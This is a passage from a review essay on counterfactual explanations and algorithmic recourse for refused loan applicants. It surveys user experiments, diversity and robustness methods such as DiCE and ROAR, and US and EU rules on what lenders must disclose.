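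Participants' explanations show why the weights failed. One participant would rather have moved from a private company to a government job than borrowed less, a preference the weights didn't account for. When participants ranked the features by how willing they were to change them, two put loan amount at the same end of the ranking, but one put credit score right next to it and the other put credit score at the opposite end.

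Some participants also chose a recommendation mainly because they found the other unacceptable, usually for changing some feature by an implausible amount. This suggests that people don't just add up the difficulty of all the changes, and may reject a plan with a low total because one change is too large.

The researchers used both observations in a larger study with 41 participants over two days. Their model includes a limit on how much each person will change each feature, and a distance with weights estimated from that person's choices. It predicted which recommendation people preferred with 84.37% accuracy. Closeness can therefore be a good guide to people's choices if the distance reflects how each person trades off features, as the proponents of personal costs argue. However, the participants were choosing for imaginary applications, in an artificial dataset with five features.

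### Learning from close counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations are also meant to help people understand how a model makes decisions. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested whether people learn more from the closest counterfactuals or from plausible ones. They expected people to learn more from the plausible ones.

In their online game, the Alien Zoo, players feed a pack of ten aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grows or shrinks depending on its diet, but players don't know at first which plants matter. The pack grows faster with more of plant 2, but only if the diet also includes one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. The other two plants have no effect.

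After every second feeding, the game showed players their last two diets and, for each, a diet that would have worked better. One group saw the closest better diet. The other group saw the closest better diet that appeared in the model's training data. Players fed the aliens 12 times, and the ten best players won a bonus.

The researchers recruited 100 players and excluded 26 who rushed, failed attention checks or kept giving the same answers. Among the remaining 74, the 40 who saw the closest diets ended up with larger packs than the 34 who saw plausible ones. The difference was statistically significant only in the last two rounds, not over the game as a whole (p = 0.11). Because pack size carries over between rounds, small advantages in earlier rounds may have built up by the end.

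Both groups of players found the feedback about equally helpful, with average ratings of 3.70 for the closest diets and 3.64 for the plausible ones. The more successful group was also no better at naming the plants that mattered. So people can get more use out of one kind of explanation without liking it more or being able to say what they learned.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a diet similar to the player's own may be easier to understand, and that players may try harder when they feel they have only just missed. Some people in the car loan experiment instead responded to a near miss with disbelief. One difference is that players could test the suggestion immediately, while a refused applicant has to trust the lender.

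This result is weaker evidence against plausible profiles than it may appear. The full dataset contained every possible combination of leaves equally often, and the researchers trained the model on a small sample of it so that the closest and plausible diets would differ. A diet missing from the sample was just as possible as one in it, so the plausible group saw diets that were farther from their own without being more realistic. In lending, by contrast, a combination of income and savings may be missing from the data because hardly anyone can achieve it.

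The game also can't show which advice is easier to follow, because it compares how much people learn from near and far examples that take the same effort to try. Adding a leaf takes one click, whichever plant it comes from. Every diet is available to every player, and changing one plant doesn't affect the others. Kuhl and colleagues point out that none of this holds for a bank's customers, who can't get younger and whose income affects their savings. A player can recover from a bad choice in the next round, while the loan applicant would need two years to find out whether staying in the job had worked.

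### How close is close enough?

People may also misunderstand what a target requires of them. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, gave 252 American adults explanations of refused loans. About half saw a single set of target values, such as an income of $854. The rest saw a range for each feature, such as an income between $412 and $1,013. Any application with every feature in its range was certain to be approved.

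Participants then answered 12 questions about which change would be most likely to get the loan, whether a new application would succeed, or which feature of an approved application would lead to a refusal if it changed slightly. People who saw ranges got 9.24 right on average, compared with 5.46 for those who saw single targets. They were also more confident and more satisfied. Presenting the explanation as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines made no significant difference to scores.

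Part of this gap is unsurprising, because ranges contain more information. A single target doesn't determine what happens to an application that falls slightly to one side of it. Some people dealt with this uncertainty by judging applications by how close they were to the target. In their written comments, 45 of the 125 people who saw single targets described doing this, compared with 14 of the 127 who saw ranges.

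This habit is risky if the target is the nearest counterfactual, which lies on the decision boundary. Suppose the loan applicant aims for an income of $56,000 and reaches $55,800, with savings and tenure unchanged. They have achieved 97.5% of the raise and would probably feel they had done what the lender asked, but their score is 69.8, so the lender refuses them again. If the lender had said "at least $56,000, with no drop in savings or tenure", they would have known they were still short.

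Of the 252 participants, 69 also expressed confusion about why the explanation contained those particular values, especially when the advice was counterintuitive, such as asking for a larger loan. A few suspected that the system was "predatory" or "sketchy". As in the car loan experiment, people weren't satisfied with knowing what would change the decision if they couldn't see why. But VanNostrand and colleagues didn't compare near targets with distant ones, so we can't tell from their results whether a closer target causes more or less confusion.

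### Do people like closer explanations?

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared automated metrics with people's ratings of counterfactuals. Between them, 167 participants rated 85 counterfactuals for predictions of whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese someone is, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants judged whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged these five ratings into an overall score.

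Across all 85 counterfactuals, the correlations of proximity and sparsity with the overall score were below 0.1 in size, so the amount of change barely predicted how good people found the explanation. Combining metrics didn't help much either. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations of seven metrics in several kinds of statistical model, and even the best kind was, on average, worse at predicting ratings than guessing the mean.

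In the mushroom dataset, several metrics, including proximity and sparsity, correlated negatively (−0.38 to −0.64) with satisfaction, sufficiency of detail or the overall score. Most correlations were positive in the obesity dataset, and they were weak and mixed in the heart disease dataset.

The researchers interpret the mushroom result as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, but it may mean the opposite. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), so a lower number is a better rating. Proximity and sparsity, as the researchers define them, both increase as the change gets bigger. A negative correlation would then mean people gave better ratings to larger changes. The researchers' interpretation is right only if they reversed the scale before calculating the correlations, and they don't mention doing so. The average ratings can't settle this,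 because the researchers could have reversed the scale for one analysis and not the other. Reversing the scale changes the sign of a correlation but not its size, so the overall relationship is weak either way.

The study has other limitations. The program that generated the counterfactuals favoured close and plausible ones, so participants may have seen few distant ones for comparison. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more. Participants also had no personal stake in the predictions, and nobody can act on a counterfactual that changes a mushroom's smell. The ratings therefore measure how much people liked an explanation, not whether they could act on it. The researchers suggest studying actionability in future work.

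### Doable and believable

Distance predicts little about which counterfactuals people like. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) examined which qualities predict satisfaction. They analysed ratings by 206 people but excluded ten of them for careless or unreliable answers. Each person rated 30 counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. In one counterfactual, a 31-year-old divorced woman who worked 20 hours a week needed a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary.

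The two best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility and trust. Domnich and colleagues use "feasibility" to mean how realistic and doable the changes seem to the person judging them, not whether the changes stay within stated limits. They use "trust" to mean the belief that the changes would produce the desired result. On a six-point scale, a rating one point higher for either quality was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction when the other ratings stayed the same. Completeness was the next strongest predictor, at 0.17 points.

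These two qualities may explain the mixed results of the car loan experiment. A very small change looks doable, but people may doubt it would get them the loan. A very large change may look like a convincing reason for the refusal but an impossible plan. If people want advice to be both doable and believable, making it closer could make it more doable but less believable. This is only a hypothesis, because Domnich and colleagues didn't test whether distance affected either rating.

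Their results also suggest that an explanation can be too simple. Participants rated complexity on a scale from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), and they tended to be most satisfied with explanations near the middle. Domnich and colleagues cite Zemla and colleagues, who found that people preferred explanations of everyday events that combined several causes to those that gave only one. A method that always changes as few features as possible may therefore produce explanations that seem incomplete.

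The link between feasibility and satisfaction may be partly an artefact, because the same people gave all the ratings, and someone with a good general impression of an explanation is likely to rate it highly on everything. Ratings of most of the qualities did rise and fall together. All seven ratings explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and the five other than feasibility and trust still explained 58%. The evidence would be stronger if researchers changed only how doable a recommendation was and found that satisfaction changed too.

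A questionnaire in *One counterfactual does not make an explanation* comes closer to this. It compared counterfactuals that changed a direct cause of an outcome with ones that changed a cause people could act on. Participants preferred the actionable ones even when the cause affected the outcome only through a longer chain of events. Suppose a lender looked only at savings, and an applicant could save more only by earning more. Participants would presumably prefer an explanation that mentioned higher income to one that mentioned higher savings.

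### From willingness to action

The experiments give different answers depending on what they measured:

| Response | Did closer counterfactuals do better? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the explanation | No, according to Tominaga and colleagues | The features on the list didn't decide the outcome |
| Liking the explanation | Hardly any relation across three datasets in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* | Participants had no stake in the predictions |
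| Learning the rule | Yes, in the last two rounds of the game by Kuhl and colleagues | Every change was possible and took the same effort |
| Choosing between two recommendations | Somewhat, in the pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics* | 20 people, and pairs chosen because two distances disagreed |
| Saying one would act | Yes, but only at short distances, according to Tominaga and colleagues | Nobody had to act |

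The last two responses fit the argument from effort best, and they are also the most relevant to recourse. The plans that people chose in GAM Coach, the tool by Wang and colleagues, fit it too, since they changed only about two features on average. These results support using distance to rule out drastic plans. They give much less support to using it to rank the remaining plans, because willingness stopped falling at longer distances and people disagreed about which features were hard to change.

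No participant in these experiments was trying to get a real decision reversed. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, by Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, used internship applications to compare counterfactuals with other kinds of advice, rather than closer counterfactuals with more distant ones. To test closeness directly, a lender would have to give refused applicants recommendations that differ in closeness and track what they did.

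Such a lender could randomly assign applicants to three groups. One would receive the nearest feasible counterfactual, another would receive the plan that was easiest given what they said they could change and how hard each change would be, and the third would receive only the refusal. The third group is necessary because some changes happen without advice. Years in the job increase for anyone who stays, so an applicant who reaches four years may not have been following a recommendation.

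Before anyone acted, the lender could ask applicants how hard each plan looked. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) presents a questionnaire for measuring how actionable people find an explanation. The role a participant took significantly affected the ratings, which is a good reason to ask real applicants rather than people imagining a refusal. The lender could then record which changes people started and finished, how much time and money they spent, and whether they reapplied and got the loan. Comparing the time and money spent with the original distances would show whether closer recommendations had been easier.

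The lender would need to count everyone in each group, including those who gave up. Otherwise, a method could look good because only the people with the easiest plans finished them. The lender would also need to record whether people got approved, not just whether they completed their plans. Suppose that of 100 people who receive the nearest counterfactual, 40 make all or nearly all of the change, but only 20 get approved because the other 20 fall just short. Of 100 who receive a more demanding plan, 30 carry it out and 27 get approved. The more demanding plan gets more people a loan even though fewer people act on it.

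If 30% of one group and 20% of another carried out their plans, a test with roughly 300 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The time required is a bigger obstacle than the number of applicants. The loan applicant's nearest counterfactual would take two years to carry out, so the test would have to last at least that long, and the lender would have to keep the same model throughout or judge returning applicants by the old one.

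## Is one nearest target better than reasons or several options?

The experiments so far mostly compared one target with another. A lender could instead tell applicants which factors mattered most to the decision and let them work out a plan. This gives less precise guidance than a target, but applicants can use what they know about their own lives. A lender choosing a target doesn't know, for example, when an applicant's contract ends.

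### An internship and a hidden timetable

Upadhyay and colleagues tested this with advice that was always possible to follow but sometimes badly timed. Participants acted as career counsellors for students who had been refused an internship. For each student, they saw an explanation of the refusal and a CV that rated four skills from zero to five stars. They then chose up to four courses for the student to take before reapplying. Each course added one star to one skill, but many ran only in some of the next three semesters.

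The counsellors had to get each student accepted in as few semesters as possible. The students were struggling to pay their rent and might have to drop out if they waited too long. Counsellors earned a bonus of five cents if their plan succeeded in two semesters, one cent if it succeeded in three, and nothing if it failed.

A linear model made the decisions. Its weights for the four skills were 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so one star in the most important skill counted as much as four in the least important. Every student needed at least three more stars, and seven combinations of courses would get them accepted. The model's inputs didn't include the timetable or the student's finances.

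Experiment 1 compared counterfactuals with what Upadhyay and colleagues call reason codes. The counterfactual showed the nearest CV that the model would have accepted. The reason codes listed the three most important skills in order, without numbers. Each participant worked with both. In half the tasks, a student could finish the courses in the counterfactual within two semesters. In the other half, those courses took three semesters, although another combination took only two. In these tasks, the reason codes were also harder to use, because no course in the most important skill ran in the first semester.

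Of the 118 people who finished the experiment, 100 passed the attention checks. Their plans succeeded about equally often with counterfactuals (78.5%) and with reasons (77.2%). But when the timetable clashed with the counterfactual, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.47 with reasons. When the timetable fitted, the averages were 2.00 and 2.08. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so when the timetable clashed, about nine in ten successful plans based on counterfactuals took three, compared with about half of those based on reasons.

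Most participants copied the counterfactual closely. Those who saw reasons mentioned time more often, and many chose courses in the second most important skill because courses in the first ran too late. Given the bonuses, copying a three-semester counterfactual was often too cautious. A two-semester plan paid five times as much, so it was worth trying if it had more than a one-in-five chance of success. But someone who has seen only one successful CV can't easily estimate that chance.

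Even so, 74% of participants preferred counterfactuals, usually because they liked having exact numbers to aim for. One participant who preferred reasons wrote that reasons felt "more like advice" and left more choice. So, at least in this task, people's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them.

### How much the timetable result shows

Compared with reasons, the counterfactual lengthened plans by 0.43 semesters when it clashed with the timetable and shortened them by 0.08 when it fitted. On these figures, reasons lead to faster plans on average if more than about one case in six involves a clash. Upadhyay and colleagues consider the clashing timetable more realistic, because no algorithm can account for everything that matters to an applicant. Applicants surely often have circumstances that the algorithm doesn't know about, but many of these won't conflict with its advice, and we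 can't tell from the experiment how often they do.

The semester averages also leave out plans that failed, so a risky quick plan that fails lowers the acceptance rate but doesn't change the average time. This probably matters little in Experiment 1, where acceptance rates were similar for both kinds of timetable, but it matters more in Experiment 3.

The reasons in this experiment were also better than those many applicants get. They ranked skills by their true weights in a simple model where more stars always helped, and participants had a list of courses that would add stars. A refused borrower who reads "length of employment" may not know how much it counted, and has no such list. The counterfactuals had advantages too, since they were always accurate and each course was certain to add its star.

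Participants were crowdworkers planning for invented students, with a few cents at stake. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that positive results from such a task may not apply elsewhere, but argue that the negative result still shows how counterfactuals can fail. That argument is reasonable because real applicants have hidden circumstances beyond a timetable. But the experiment tested only the nearest counterfactual, so it can't show whether a more distant one would have worked better.

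Experiment 2 tested whether more detailed reasons would help. Participants saw either the same ranked list or a bar chart showing each skill's weight by the length of its bar. Among the 100 people analysed, acceptance rates were 81.0% with the chart and 79.2% with the list, which isn't a significant difference. When timetables clashed, the chart led to slightly slower plans, averaging 2.62 semesters compared with 2.52 for the list. When the timetable fitted, the averages were 2.09 with the chart and 2.06 with the list.

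The chart may have made the top skill too tempting. One participant said they took two astronomy courses because astronomy was "almost double the importance of the others". That choice makes sense if the only goal is acceptance, but not if the course runs in the last semester. As in the first experiment, most people (76%) preferred the more detailed explanation, although it didn't help them.

### Offering several different targets

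Supporters of counterfactuals can reply that the problem is giving only one. Wachter and colleagues suggested early on that several different counterfactuals might often be more helpful than the closest one, and that the choice should depend on what the person can do. If the lender doesn't know whether an applicant can stay in their job, it can offer one option that requires staying and another that doesn't.

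Suppose an applicant has a 40% chance of being able to follow any given option. If these chances are independent, the chance of being able to follow at least one is 64% with two options and 87% with four. But if all the options depend on the same thing, such as keeping the current job, offering more doesn't help.

A program that simply returns the two nearest counterfactuals will often return two that are nearly the same. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE to avoid this. It searches for a whole set of counterfactuals at once and rewards the set for being varied. For counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$, the measure of diversity is

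$$\text{diversity} = \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)},$$

where $d$ is the distance between two counterfactuals and det is the determinant, a single number calculated from the whole table $K$. With two counterfactuals, this simplifies to

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{1}{\big(1 + d(c_1, c_2)\big)^2}.$$

If the two options are identical, their distance and diversity are both 0. As they move apart, the diversity approaches 1. Most of the increase comes at small distances, so separating two near-duplicates adds far more diversity than further separating two options that are already different.

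DiCE then looks for the set that minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \text{loss}\big(f(c_i)\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K).$$

The first term penalises counterfactuals that the model, $f$, doesn't approve. It falls to zero once the model's score for approval reaches about 0.73, so DiCE favours scores a little above the usual threshold of 0.5 but doesn't reward going higher than 0.73. The second term keeps counterfactuals close to the applicant's profile, $x$, and the third rewards diversity. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much closeness and diversity count. The more recent method by Sanderson and colleagues still uses a determinant to reward diversity.

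The loan applicant's original options show how these terms interact. The table uses the earlier scaled L1 distance, which adds up the features' distances where DiCE would average them:

| Pair of options | Average distance from the applicant | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 raise, or $7,000 raise and $2,000 more in savings | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 2 more years in the job, or $8,000 raise | 0.45 | 0.72 |
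| 2 more years in the job, or $16,000 more in savings | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| $8,000 raise, or $16,000 more in savings | 0.65 | 0.81 |

With equal weights on closeness and diversity, the best of these pairs is two more years in the job or an $8,000 raise. If diversity has more than about 2.8 times the weight of closeness, the best pair is the raise or the savings, which leaves out the nearest option, staying in the job. Someone therefore has to choose the weights, as well as the scale for distance.

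Diversity in this sense also differs from variety in what people have to do. The pair that wins with equal weights changes two different features, but both options fail for an applicant whose employer is about to close. Adding savings to the list would help this person more, even though that pair scores only slightly higher on diversity. The formula can't account for this because it uses only the recorded features. DiCE, the method from Mothilal and colleagues, lets users set ranges and choose which features can change, so it can exclude these options if the applicant mentions the problem first.

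### What a second counterfactual changed

In Experiment 3, Upadhyay and colleagues compared the list of reasons with two counterfactuals shown side by side. One was the nearest accepted CV and the other came from the remaining six successful combinations. Among the 102 people analysed, acceptance was clearly higher with two counterfactuals, at 88.1% compared with 72.3%, and the advantage held for every kind of timetable. The effect on time depended on whether at least one of the two fitted:

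| Timetable | Two counterfactuals: average semesters | Reasons: average semesters |
|---|---|---|
| Both counterfactuals take two semesters | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| One takes two semesters and the other takes three | 2.13 | 2.34 |
| Both take three semesters | 2.95 | 2.36 |

The middle row supports offering several options. Participants could see which counterfactual the student could finish sooner, and most chose it. In the last row, both counterfactuals had the same obstacle. Participants mostly followed one of them anyway, and some felt that they had no choice. One explained that the student would risk eviction "no matter what", because calculus wasn't available in the autumn. Yet many of the participants who saw only the reasons found faster plans.

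Reasons do much better in the last row, but that row covers only successful plans. If the overall acceptance rates also applied to this timetable, about 46 of 100 students whose counsellors saw the reasons would get the internship after two semesters, and another 26 after three. With two counterfactuals, about 4 would get it after two semesters and another 84 after three. Two counterfactuals would therefore help more students in total, about 88 compared with 72, but most of them would wait longer. A student who is about to be evicted may prefer reasons, while one who can wait should prefer two counterfactuals.

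Again, 75% of participants preferred the counterfactuals. Upadhyay and colleagues recommend that counterfactual researchers focus on offering several counterfactuals, and that other researchers look for different kinds of explanation. Because two counterfactuals did partly better than reasons, the researchers consider interactive tools like GAM Coach promising candidates for the same kind of test, though such tools may have to deal more explicitly with the limits institutions place on disclosure.

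### Telling people what to do

A target also leaves out how to reach it. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) propose adding a suggested action. A counterfactual might state that an applicant who earns $30,000 would need to earn $42,000. A directive explanation would also suggest a way to earn more, either specific, such as finding a second job, or general, such as looking for ways to increase income.

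They propose generating such advice by solving a planning problem. The program starts with the person's current profile and a list of actions, each with a cost and probabilities for its possible results, and searches for a plan that leads to the counterfactual. The causal methods described earlier mostly choose a set of changes and predict the result, whereas a plan can specify what to do next if an action fails. For example, an applicant who asks for a raise and doesn't get it could then start looking for another job. However, someone has to supply the actions, costs and probabilities, and a lender usually doesn't know them.

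Singh and colleagues showed crowdworkers 15 loan decisions and analysed the answers of 54 participants. For each decision, participants ranked a plain counterfactual, one with a specific action and one with a general type of action. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, using common financial advice, and kept them about the same length. Specific actions came first in 49% of the rankings, general ones in 26%, and plain counterfactuals in 25%.

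Six of the 15 decisions were approvals, and their explanations described what would have led to a refusal. Among the nine refusals, which matter more for recourse, participants put a specific action first about 55% of the time and a plain counterfactual first 20% of the time.

But for one of the refusals, they were almost evenly split. The directive explanations suggested that the applicant, Evan, change jobs, find a second job or get a promotion. Several participants found this condescending, and one wrote that getting a better job "is easier said than done". Singh and colleagues note that financial advice websites make the same suggestions, and that people may accept such advice when they look for it but resent it in a refusal letter. Plain counterfactuals avoid this problem because they don't suggest actions, but Evan would still have to work out what to do.

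These results are about preferences, and the participants played loan officers choosing what to tell a customer. Upadhyay and colleagues' participants preferred counterfactuals even when reasons led to faster plans, so a preference for directives doesn't show that they work better. Naming a specific action could make the timetable problem worse, since it narrows the person's attention further. General suggestions let people use more of what they know, but Singh and colleagues didn't test whether this leads to better plans. Like other supporters of personal recourse, they suggest talking to people to find out how hard each action would be for them.

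### What each extra option gives away

Offering more targets creates risks for the lender. Barocas and colleagues warn that a tool for exploring changes could let someone reconstruct the model, and their warning also applies to a varied list of counterfactuals. Lenders want to protect their trade secrets and prevent gaming, when applicants change the recorded features without becoming more likely to repay. For example, someone could borrow $16,000 from a relative, keep it in a savings account until the lender approves the loan, and then return it.

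In a simple case, a lender can give away the whole model with very few options. The loan applicant could get approved with an income of $56,000, savings of $28,000 or four years in the job. Suppose the applicant knows that the lender adds up weighted features and that each of these options only just succeeds. Call the weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, and scale them so that the threshold is 1:

$$56a + 12b + 2c = 1, \qquad 48a + 28b + 2c = 1, \qquad 48a + 12b + 4c = 1.$$

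Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $8a = 16b$, so $1,000 of savings counts half as much as $1,000 of income. Subtracting the third from the first gives $8a = 2c$, so a year in the job counts four times as much as $1,000 of income. Substituting these into the first equation gives $70a = 1$. Three options are therefore enough to work out the lender's exact rule, including the threshold of 70.

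Complicated models need far more examples, and a refused applicant usually receives only a few. But applicants can share their letters, and an interactive tool can give a single user many examples. DiCE aims past the boundary, which makes each example less exact. Upadhyay and colleagues limited Experiment 3 to two counterfactuals because larger sets could reveal the rule.

Upadhyay and colleagues do question this secrecy, though. If applicants could use the model freely, they could check any plan themselves and wouldn't need to rely on the lender's explanation. The researchers warn that research which always accepts the institution's limits on disclosure may keep favouring institutions, and suggest that fixing this may need a change in policy more than a technical solution.

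### The power to choose what to reveal

As long as the model stays secret, the lender decides which part of it the applicant sees. This choice can delay the applicant. In the Experiment 3 tasks where both counterfactuals took three semesters, a letter describing a faster route would have been just as accurate. The researchers had nothing to gain from delaying anyone, but a lender may profit more from some choices than from others. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that uses this freedom to steer a borrower towards a high-interest loan.

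An explanation can also mislead by leaving out what has to stay the same. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who learns that she needs a higher income and less debt, but not that the lender counts length of employment. She could change jobs to earn more and be refused again because she is new to the job. She could have foreseen this from a list of reasons that included length of employment, even if it gave no target.

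Giving applicants more options would reduce the lender's control over their choices but reveal more of the model. Barocas and colleagues don't think lenders can avoid this conflict. At a minimum, they want the law to make lenders disclose how they generate their explanations. An applicant told that a letter contains the nearest counterfactual on a particular scale would at least know that there may be other routes. Barocas and colleagues also call for research on what people do with explanations after being refused, including records of the routes that worked for similar applicants.

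### What lenders have to tell refused applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must disclose the principal reasons for its decision. If it uses a scoring system, these must be factors the system actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The rule sets no fixed number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

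The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, a notice may give the reason as "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A lawful notice can therefore omit both the direction and the amount of change needed. Such a notice is much less informative than the reasons in the internship experiments, where participants knew that more stars were always better.

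The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons in a scoring system. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. The table applies both to the loan applicant, with invented averages for the other applicants:

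| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 48 | 54 | 6 | 51 | 3 |
| Savings | 6 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| Years in job | 8 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 4 |

The first method gives income as the main reason, and the second gives savings. The nearest counterfactual leaves both unchanged and adds two more years in the job. All three accurately describe the same decision, but they answer different questions. Neither of the first two methods measures how hard a factor is to change, or whether changing it would be enough to get the loan.

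Barocas and colleagues argue that principal reasons and counterfactuals serve different purposes. Principal reasons justify the decision, so they may include a serious weakness that the applicant can't do much about. Counterfactuals describe an easy change that would get the applicant approved, and may leave that weakness out. This matters because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination, and applicants may need to know what counted against them to challenge a decision. A lender that replaced its notice with the nearest counterfactual could also break the rule by leaving out a principal reason. For example, if the lender used the first method, a letter that mentioned only years in the job would omit income.

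Congress also hoped the reasons would be useful to applicants. The law's legislative history, quoted by Barocas and colleagues, predicted that refused applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". But notices don't reliably tell them this, because a notice needn't say whether a factor was too high or too low. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that used a credit score to list up to four key factors that lowered it, or five in some cases. Under the CFPB's commentary, this list doesn't replace the reasons for the lender's own decision.

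The CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, three changes took effect on 21 July. The rule narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, restricts special credit programmes, and removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that harmed a protected group. None of these changes affects what a refusal notice must contain. But removing the effects test may make the reasons in the notice less useful for contesting a decision, since an applicant who learns that a neutral-looking factor counted heavily has one less ground for a claim. A lawsuit in the federal court for the District of Columbia seeks to overturn the new rule, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation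 B*.

European law has long been less clear. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no binding right to an explanation. They added that any such right would cover only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and that the GDPR gave little support to people who wanted to understand a decision, contest it or change the next one. They proposed counterfactuals partly because companies could provide them without waiting for such a right, for both favourable and unfavourable decisions.

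The Article 29 Working Party, then responsible for official interpretations of EU data protection law, went further. According to Barocas and colleagues, it concluded that the GDPR requires at least an explanation of the specific decision. A counterfactual might satisfy that duty, but so might an explanation that offers no way to change the outcome. Under either reading, the GDPR did not require advice that a person could act on. Both readings predate the EU's AI Act of 2024, so they don't settle what a European lender must tell a refused applicant in late 2026.

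American lenders may add a counterfactual to the principal reasons the law requires them to give. Applicants who received both would have a target and some basis for adapting it to their own circumstances. None of the three internship experiments tested this combination, since participants always saw one or the other while they planned. An experiment that gave people both could show whether they use the reasons to find a faster route or just copy the target.

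## Does a minimal change still work when the person reapplies?

Advice helps a refused applicant only if the lender approves them after they follow it. The loan applicant's nearest counterfactual requires two more years in the same job. In that time, the lender may replace its model, and the applicant's other circumstances may change.

### Just across the boundary

The nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary or barely past it, so it leaves little or no margin for error. According to *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), researchers want advice to withstand small changes in the person's data, in how precisely the person follows it, and in the model.

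The table applies a small change of each kind to the loan applicant, after either the $8,000 raise that the nearest counterfactual in income requires or a $10,000 raise:

| What changes | Score after $8,000 raise | Score after $10,000 raise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70, approved | 72, approved |
| The threshold rises from 70 to 72 | 70, refused | 72, approved |
| A year in the job earns 3.5 points instead of 4 | 69, refused | 71, approved |
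| Savings fall by $1,000 | 69.5, refused | 71.5, approved |
| The raise is $200 smaller than planned | 69.8, refused | 71.8, approved |

The extra $2,000 is a safety margin. It increases the scaled distance from 0.5 to 10 / 16 = 0.625, so the applicant has to change their income by a quarter more. The margin would still be too small if the threshold rose to 73. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) proves a general trade-off between the size of the recommended change and the probability that a model update will invalidate the advice.

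### Several equally good models

A lender could invalidate its advice by switching models, even without collecting new data. Different models often fit the same records about equally well but treat individual applicants differently, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) tested whether advice based on one model would also work under others whose error rates were within about five percentage points. They used the Give Me Some Credit and home equity datasets, and tried advice from linear models on other linear models and on random forests, and the reverse.

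Pawelczyk and colleagues compared two methods that look for small changes, one of them the program by Ustun and colleagues, with a third that uses an autoencoder to stay near realistic profiles. The realistic advice carried over to other models better in almost every comparison, but it also required larger changes. They prove that, under one fixed model and with a perfect autoencoder, the realistic counterfactual is less than twice as far from the person's current profile as the nearest counterfactual.

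In one example, a refused borrower had made three payments 30 to 59 days late and four more than 90 days late. The program by Ustun and colleagues suggested reducing the payments 30 to 59 days late from three to two, but adding two that were 60 to 89 days late. The autoencoder method suggested having no late payments at all. Most sensible models favour people who pay on time, so the second suggestion should still work if the model changes. But the borrower can't undo late payments, so advice that works under many models can be harder to follow.

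### Planning for the worst model

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, build the margin into the search. Their method, ROAR, solves

$$\min_{x''}\ \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \ell\big(M_\delta(x''), \text{approve}\big) + \lambda\, c(x, x'').$$

Here $x''$ is the recommended profile, $c$ is the cost of reaching it from $x$, and $\Delta$ is a set of changes that the lender might make to its model. $M_\delta$ is the model after change $\delta$, and $\ell$ is a penalty that shrinks as that model gets closer to approving. The program finds the change in $\Delta$ that most increases the penalty for the current recommendation, then adjusts the recommendation to account for that change. It repeats these two steps until the recommendation stops changing.

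Suppose the invented lender might change the value of a year in the job to anything from 3 to 5 points. The opponent picks 3, which lowers the applicant's present score to 60, 10 points short. The applicant could make up the gap by staying another 3⅓ years, a distance of 0.67, or by getting a $10,000 raise, a distance of 0.625. The method therefore recommends the raise, even though staying two more years was the nearest option under the current model. Allowing for error can change which feature the applicant should work on, as well as how much it needs to change.

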